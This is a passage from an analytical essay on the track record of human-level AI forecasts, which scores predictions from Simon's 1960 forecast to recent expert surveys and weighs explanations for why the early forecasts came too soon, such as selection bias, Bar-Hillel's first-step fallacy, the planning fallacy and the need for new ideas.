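Müller and Bostrom wrote that predictions tend to cluster around "in 25 years or so", no matter when one asks. Ten years later, Sarma and colleagues described a "persistent 15-to-25-year horizon bias" and said that early expert surveys had revealed it. But the pattern came from pooled individual statements, and the survey medians mostly contradict it.

Sarma and colleagues ask whether the 2047 median continues the old habit, since it was 24 years ahead when the respondents gave it. It seems to only if we ignore the two previous surveys, which had horizons of 45 and 38 years. They also repeat, without the correction, the claim that expert forecasts were "indistinguishable" from those of non-experts.

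Language models drafted most of the RAND review, and its human authors checked the references. But confirming that a cited paper contains a claim would not reveal that the paper's authors had since accepted a correction. Müller and Bostrom had also repeated the clustering claim, without using a model.

### Has human-level AI arrived?

In late 2026, people disagree about whether the human-level AI these forecasts describe already exists, partly because they define it differently. Sarma and colleagues define AGI mainly as systems that can do most economically valuable work at least as well as people, while Grace's surveys asked about machines that outperform people at every task. A machine could meet the first standard long before the second.

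The case that human-level AI has arrived is stronger than it was a year ago. Models now produce important mathematics, translate ordinary text about as well as many professionals, and win Turing's imitation game. But they remain much better at some tasks than at others. Sarma and colleagues point out that a system that beats people in 80% of fields may be very close to AGI or very far from it, depending on what the other 20% contains. They also doubt that high test scores are enough to show that AGI has arrived. By February 2026 Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think had scored roughly 85% on a reasoning test designed to resist memorisation, but Sarma and colleagues could not tell whether this showed better abstract reasoning or methods suited to the test's format.

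In a review finished early in 2026, Sarma and colleagues wrote that AGI had not arrived, although some credible forecasters, including leaders of AI laboratories, expected it within one to four years. This report's definition requires a machine to do about everything a person's mind can do. Because gaps remain, the evidence favors the view that AGI has not arrived, though reasonable people can disagree.

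The table shows what the dispute does to the scores.

| Forecast | Due date | If it arrived in 2026 | If it has not arrived |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simon, 1960 | 1980 | 46 years late, ratio 3.30 | at least 46 years late |
| 1972 poll, median | 2022 | 4 years late, ratio 1.08 | at least 4 years late |
| Müller and Bostrom, 2013, median | 2040 | 14 years early, ratio 0.48 | open |
| Grace and colleagues, 2016, median | 2061 | 35 years early, ratio 0.22 | open |

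Even if human-level AI were judged to have arrived in 2026, the optimistic forecasts of the 1960s would still be wrong. Their errors, now known only as minimums, could then be calculated exactly. Sarma and colleagues write that no AGI forecast has been resolved, but a forecast for 1980 was wrong once 1980 had passed. Only forecasts with later due dates remain unresolved, and they could change the verdict on the whole pool.

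Under Armstrong's rules, the median date in the pool was 2030, both before and after AI Impacts edited the pool. If human-level AI arrived in 2026, at least half of the forecasts gave dates that were too late, and the median time ratio is below 1. The common claim that forecasters of human-level AI have nearly always been too optimistic would then be false for this pool, though still true of its early forecasts.

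The dispute may end at different times for different forecasts because each used its own definition. Müller and Bostrom's respondents estimated when a machine would be able to carry out most human professions, many of which require manual work. As long as household robots need remote operators for unfamiliar chores, it will remain an open question whether machines meet that definition, even if most researchers become convinced that one has reached the "adult human level" of the 1972 poll.

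## Explaining why the early forecasts came too soon

Critics, psychologists and historians have offered several explanations for why the forecasts of the 1950s and 1960s came too soon. Most sound plausible, so to choose between them we can test each against the cases already scored and look for cases it doesn't fit.

### Whether there was a general bias

Early researchers may not have been too optimistic as a group. Muehlhauser found that the vast majority of early AI publications did not indicate how soon their authors expected human-level AI. Some who did make forecasts were cautious. Licklider expected people and computers to work in partnership for about 15 years before machines could think alone, but added that the 15 "may be 10 or 500". Shannon wrote in 1963 that machines smarter than people were a long way off, if they ever came. Yet in the same article he warned that forecasts of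 technology are usually "far too conservative", and two years earlier he had expected something like a science-fiction robot within 15 years.

McCarthy's views are just as hard to establish. In *Reply to Dreyfus's*, McCarthy (1986) recalled that his 1958 proposal for programs with common sense had seemed difficult to carry out, so he had always thought AI would probably be a hard scientific problem. Moravec wrote in 1988 that McCarthy had founded Stanford's AI project in 1963 to build a fully intelligent machine within a decade. Both accounts were written more than twenty years after the events they describe.

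The researchers who gave no dates may have doubted that success was near, or shared Simon's hopes and seen no reason to publish them. AI Impacts' *Publication biases toward shorter predictions* explains how the record could lean towards early dates in either case. Suppose ten people write books about the year 2050, and each expects human-level AI in a different decade of the century. The five who expect it before 2050 mention it, and the others don't. The median of all ten forecasts is about 2050, but that of the five recorded ones is in the 2020s. Collectors can add to this bias. An earlier version of the pool of AI forecasts included Kurzweil's side of his bet with Kapor as a prediction and left out Kapor's.

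Surveys should suffer less from selection bias, but Fisher and Severini (2025), in *Making AI Inevitable*, point out that about 68% of Müller and Bostrom's respondents came from conferences run by the survey's organizers. AI Impacts estimates that these biases shift the median date by less than a decade, which is far too little to explain why Simon's 1960 forecast was wrong, though selection can explain why people keep quoting it.

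Moore's 1997 survey of speech researchers is the best test of whether selection and publicity explain the early forecasts, because everyone answered the same questions and nobody could pick out only the bold answers. The median dates for everyday uses of speech recognition were still 15 to 20 years too early, judging by the 2021 answers. The respondents were specialists with no audience to impress, so something besides selection and publicity must have made them too hopeful.

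### Mistaking early success for steady progress

Bar-Hillel's explanation, the fallacy of the successful first step, was that researchers solve the easiest problems first. He wrote that early translation researchers had solved many problems quickly and felt that a working system was near, but that those problems were "just the simplest ones" (quoted in Dreyfus, *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence*, 1965).

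A project might consist of ten problems, where the first takes a month and each later one takes twice as long as the one before. After seven months, the team would have solved three. At that pace it would solve the other seven in about 16 months, but they would take 1,016 months, or about 85 years. Even a competent team could have no warning of this after seven months.

Newell is the best example, because we have his views from before and after the first successes. In 1955 he surveyed the problems of programming chess and wrote that his proposed methods were so complicated "that it is impossible to predict whether they will work". A year later, a program at Los Alamos beat a beginner on a reduced board, and his own Logic Theorist was proving theorems. In 1957, he and Simon forecast that a computer would be chess champion within ten years.

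Gelernter, who built the geometry prover, reasoned in the same way, discounting the sceptics because they had been wrong once before. In 1960 he wrote that three years earlier most experts had not expected his machine to exist by then, and that hardly any would now dispute that machines would prove interesting theorems in number theory in another three years. No machine had done so by 1963. By 1979 a program by Robert Boyer and J Moore had proved that every whole number has only one set of prime factors, though they supplied many of the intermediate steps. If that counts, Gelernter's forecast was 16 years late, with a time ratio of 6.3.

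Early success doesn't explain Turing's forecast, since he had no successful program in 1950. Extrapolating from early success also isn't always a mistake. Chess forecasters in the 1980s could do it well because they had several ratings on one scale, whereas Gelernter had one success and no scale.

People at the time could have corrected for this. Dreyfus reports that a program by the logician Hao Wang, which used no heuristics, proved all 52 theorems set for the Logic Theorist in less than five minutes. The theorems were therefore easier for a machine than Newell and Simon's results suggested, which makes proving them weaker evidence about chess. Researchers at MIT also knew of Dreyfus's criticisms, because Papert wrote a long rebuttal, *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus: A Budget of Fallacies* (1968).

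### Judging a task by how hard it feels

Mitchell blames overconfident forecasts on four mistaken assumptions. One, a broader form of Bar-Hillel's fallacy, is that progress on a narrow task is progress towards general intelligence. She quotes the engineer Stuart Dreyfus, Hubert's brother, who compared this to claiming that the first monkey to climb a tree was making progress towards the moon.

Another assumption was that what is easy for people will be easy for machines, which Moravec's paradox contradicts. Papert made this mistake when he allowed only weeks for getting a machine to recognize tools and cups. The assumption can explain why his vision forecast was worse than Simon and Newell's chess forecast, but not why the chess forecast was also decades too early, since championship chess is hard for people. A contemporary could have avoided the mistake about vision, because Shannon had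 named pattern recognition as a hard problem five years before Papert's plan.

Mitchell's next assumption is that a program has the abilities its parts are named after. In 1976 Drew McDermott warned against "wishful mnemonics", his term for calling part of a program UNDERSTAND or GOAL and then believing the label. He suggested renaming the part G0034 and seeing whether anyone still thought it understood something. The General Problem Solver, which Newell, Shaw and Simon wrote after the Logic Theorist, is a good example. It solved the missionaries and cannibals river-crossing puzzle and others of similar difficulty. In 1962 Newell admitted that most of the problems of organising such programs remained unsolved to some extent. Misleading names can't explain the failures of forecasts based on calculations per second, such as Kurzweil's for 2019.

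The names of tests can also mislead the scorer. Mitchell describes how programs beat people on a "reading comprehension" dataset, and headlines announced that computers were getting better than humans at reading. But some of the programs had learned statistical shortcuts to the answers. A scorer who treated those headlines as the date a forecast about reading came true would understate its delay.

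The last assumption Mitchell criticizes is that intelligence depends on the brain and not the body. Her criticism, like Dreyfus's similar argument, fits the slow progress in household robots but not the success of language models.

### Underestimating the computing needed

Muehlhauser notes that a 2015 Samsung phone was 2.9 million times as fast as the IBM 704 that Minsky discussed in 1961, and nobody could make the phone match human intelligence either.

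Insufficient computing power best explains why the chess forecasts came too soon, because programs improved as computers got faster. It explains the forecasts that depended on hardware least well, because the hardware that Turing and Moravec said was needed arrived early but the intelligence they predicted did not. Their estimates may have been too low because they left out the computing needed for training, but that figure comes from a method nobody had in 1950 or 1988. Chess forecasters could at least have calculated how fast the number of possible move sequences grows, as Shannon did, whereas anyone forecasting conversation had no similar basis for a calculation.

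### Planning one's own work without feedback

People tend to underestimate how long their own projects will take, even when they know that similar ones ran late. Psychologists call this the planning fallacy. Armstrong and Sotala cite a 1994 paper on it by Roger Buehler, Dale Griffin and Michael Ross. In one of its studies, students expected to finish their theses in about 34 days on average but took about 55, or 1.6 times as long.

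If this were the main cause, a system's builders would be more optimistic than onlookers. Gelernter and McCarthy fit that pattern. McCarthy bet on the chess programs, while Levy, who only had to play them, bet against them. But the newspapers of 1954 were more optimistic about translation than Dostert was, and Marsland, who worked on computer chess himself, answered "never" in 1984. The errors were also too large for this explanation. With the students' ratio, Simon and Newell's ten-year chess forecast would have been off by six years, not thirty.

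Cyc is the clearest exception. People tend to plan badly for work like entering facts by hand, yet Lenat's staff entered more facts than planned, with less labour. The project failed at the next step, which was for the system to learn by reading.

Armstrong and Sotala put more weight on the conditions under which experts judge well, drawing on research by James Shanteau, Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein. Experts do best on repeated tasks that give quick feedback and that they can break into parts and analyse objectively. Only one condition, that everyone expects some errors, clearly favours forecasters of human-level AI. The table applies five of the other conditions to two forecasts.

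| Condition | Computer chess champion, 1984 | Human-level AI, 1960 |
|---|---|---|
| Experts agree on what they are judging | yes, from games and ratings | no agreed definition |
| Feedback | tournaments every year | none before the due date |
| Repeated task | a new generation of programs each year | a single event |
| Objective analysis | ratings | opinion |
| Problem divides into parts | speed, depth of search, scoring of positions | nobody knew the parts |

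The chess experts of 1984 had much better conditions for forecasting but still disagreed widely. Armstrong and Sotala note that simple formulas often outperform experts, even when the formulas use the experts' own criteria. The success of the rating trend fits this finding.

Poor feedback should produce errors in both directions, so it explains the wide scatter in forecasts of human-level AI better than it explains why the early ones came too soon. Harmon checked his own expert-system forecasts every year and still overestimated sales.

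### Rewards for promising

Bar-Hillel also gave a blunter explanation. In a 1960 passage reproduced by Asia Times (2020), he wrote that translation researchers who held out for full automation had "misled themselves and the agencies which sponsored their research". Patrick Winston of MIT similarly told *Fortune* in 1982 that when money for AI was hard to get, researchers had been "locked into ever-increasing exaggeration".

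The need for money was probably not the main cause, since the boldest forecasts would then have been in grant applications. The Dartmouth proposal promised only an advance on one or more problems, while Simon made his most famous forecasts at a banquet. McCarthy bet £250 on his opinion of chess programs, which suggests he believed it. Bar-Hillel's word "themselves" matters because people who have persuaded themselves are hard to tell from people who were honestly wrong.

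Publicity spread optimistic claims more than it created them. In 1958 Newell, Shaw and Simon described their chess program as not fully debugged but good in the opening. In 1959, Dreyfus found, the mathematician Norbert Wiener told a philosophy meeting that chess machines could answer a master's moves with textbook replies into the middle game. In October 1960 a ten-year-old beginner beat Newell, Shaw and Simon's program.

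W. Ross Ashby, a pioneer of cybernetics, wrote in a review that Gelernter's prover had found a proof about isosceles triangles that the greatest mathematicians had missed for 2,000 years. Dreyfus found the same proof attributed to Pappus, who lived around 300 AD. A funder could have guarded against such claims by testing programs on new material, as ALPAC later did for translation.

### Less effort than the forecasters assumed

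Some forecasts depended on spending that never happened. In 1959 Good imagined spending perhaps $100 million on a machine good enough to design a better one, but nobody spent that on an artificial brain in the 1960s. In Britain, the cuts that followed Lighthill's survey left fewer people to do the work. But those cuts came partly because earlier forecasts had failed, so they can't explain those failures.

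A lack of money does not seem to explain why the early forecasts came too soon, because well-funded projects also fell short. The American government funded translation research generously for ten years without getting a usable system. Turing's estimate for a program that could hold a conversation, sixty programmers working for fifty years, comes to 3,000 person-years. Cyc, with about 2,000, is probably the closest anyone came to putting that much work into one hand-written program, and it never came near to holding a conversation.

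Forecasters may also have assumed that research would stay as productive as when they started. Fisher and Severini cite an estimate by economists that research productivity halves about every 13 years. On the simplest reading, a task that needed ten years at the starting pace would take a team of constant size about 14 years. The team would never finish a task that needed twenty, because all its future work would add up to less than 19 years at the starting pace. The estimate is an average over many fields, and nobody has shown that it applies to early AI. If it did, it would explain why a task forecast to take ten years took 1.4 times as long, which is again far too small a delay to explain the error in the chess forecast.

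### Steady work and new ideas

McCarthy measured what AI needed in Einsteins and Manhattan Projects, and added that "you want the Einsteins first". Armstrong and Sotala make the same distinction, calling new ideas "insight" and steady work "grind". People can forecast steady work fairly well when they are not doing it themselves. Armstrong and Sotala note that video game release dates are often optimistic but rarely wildly wrong, even though making games involves a lot of creative work. But mathematicians seldom predict when someone will solve a famous problem such as the Riemann hypothesis. Someone who forecasts that AI will arrive when computers reach a certain speed is treating the whole job as steady work, and Armstrong and Sotala accept such a forecast only if the forecaster shows that no new idea is needed.

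The need for methods that nobody yet had explains more of the cases than any other factor. Translation, vision and learning by reading all needed such methods, and they came decades late. The 1981 chip forecast, the Fifth Generation's speed target and the plan to type facts into Cyc depended on steady work, and they came true within eight years of their due dates or ahead of plan.

Sorting the cases after the fact is risky, since any task that took decades can be said to have lacked an idea. A forecaster could ask beforehand whether anyone had already done every step of the task on a small scale, and whether there were several measurements of improvement. Chess in 1984 passes both tests. Cyc in 1986 passes for entering facts but not for learning to read, since nobody had shown a program doing that. The Georgetown program of 1954 fails because Garvin had fitted its codes to particular sentences.

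The tests are less useful for chess in 1957. Shannon had already described the whole method, which suggests that only steady work remained, but he preferred programs that chose promising moves as people do, and nobody knew how to write a good one. It became clear only later, as programs' ratings rose with their speed, that faster searching was enough. The tests are also hard to apply to neural networks. In 1986 researchers could train layered networks on small problems, so no step was missing, but there was no trend to show how far the networks were from recognising photographs, which took another 26 years.

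Even with several measurements, the forecaster has to choose a curve. Many technologies follow an S-curve, growing quickly and then levelling off at a ceiling K:

size at time t = K ÷ (1 + e^(−r(t − m)))

Here r is the growth rate and m is the midpoint. Long before the midpoint, the exponential term is so much larger than 1 that the formula is nearly K × e^(r(t − m)), which is exponential growth. Early data therefore fit both curves about equally well, and forecasters choose between them based on their beliefs about technology.

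Fisher and Severini argue that this is largely what divides people who expect AI to transform society from those who don't, and their examples include errors on both sides. The American historian Henry Adams extrapolated from the growth of coal mining and expected progress to become "a straight line to infinity" by 2025. Theodore Modis, a critic of Kurzweil who prefers S-curves, estimated in 2005 that internet use would level off at around 72%, a figure he called notional. It is now about 92% in the United States.

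A careful observer at the time could have identified the part of a plan that nobody knew how to do and declined to predict when it would be done. That would have prevented Gelernter's and Lenat's forecasts, but it would not have produced a better date, because a missing idea may be found next year or in fifty years.

For translation and conversation, we can't tell from the outcomes whether ideas, computing power or data delayed progress longest, because the methods that worked became practical only when all three were available. Researchers could investigate this by training modern networks with only the computing power and digital text available in, say, 1990. If the networks translated well, ideas were the main thing missing in 1990.
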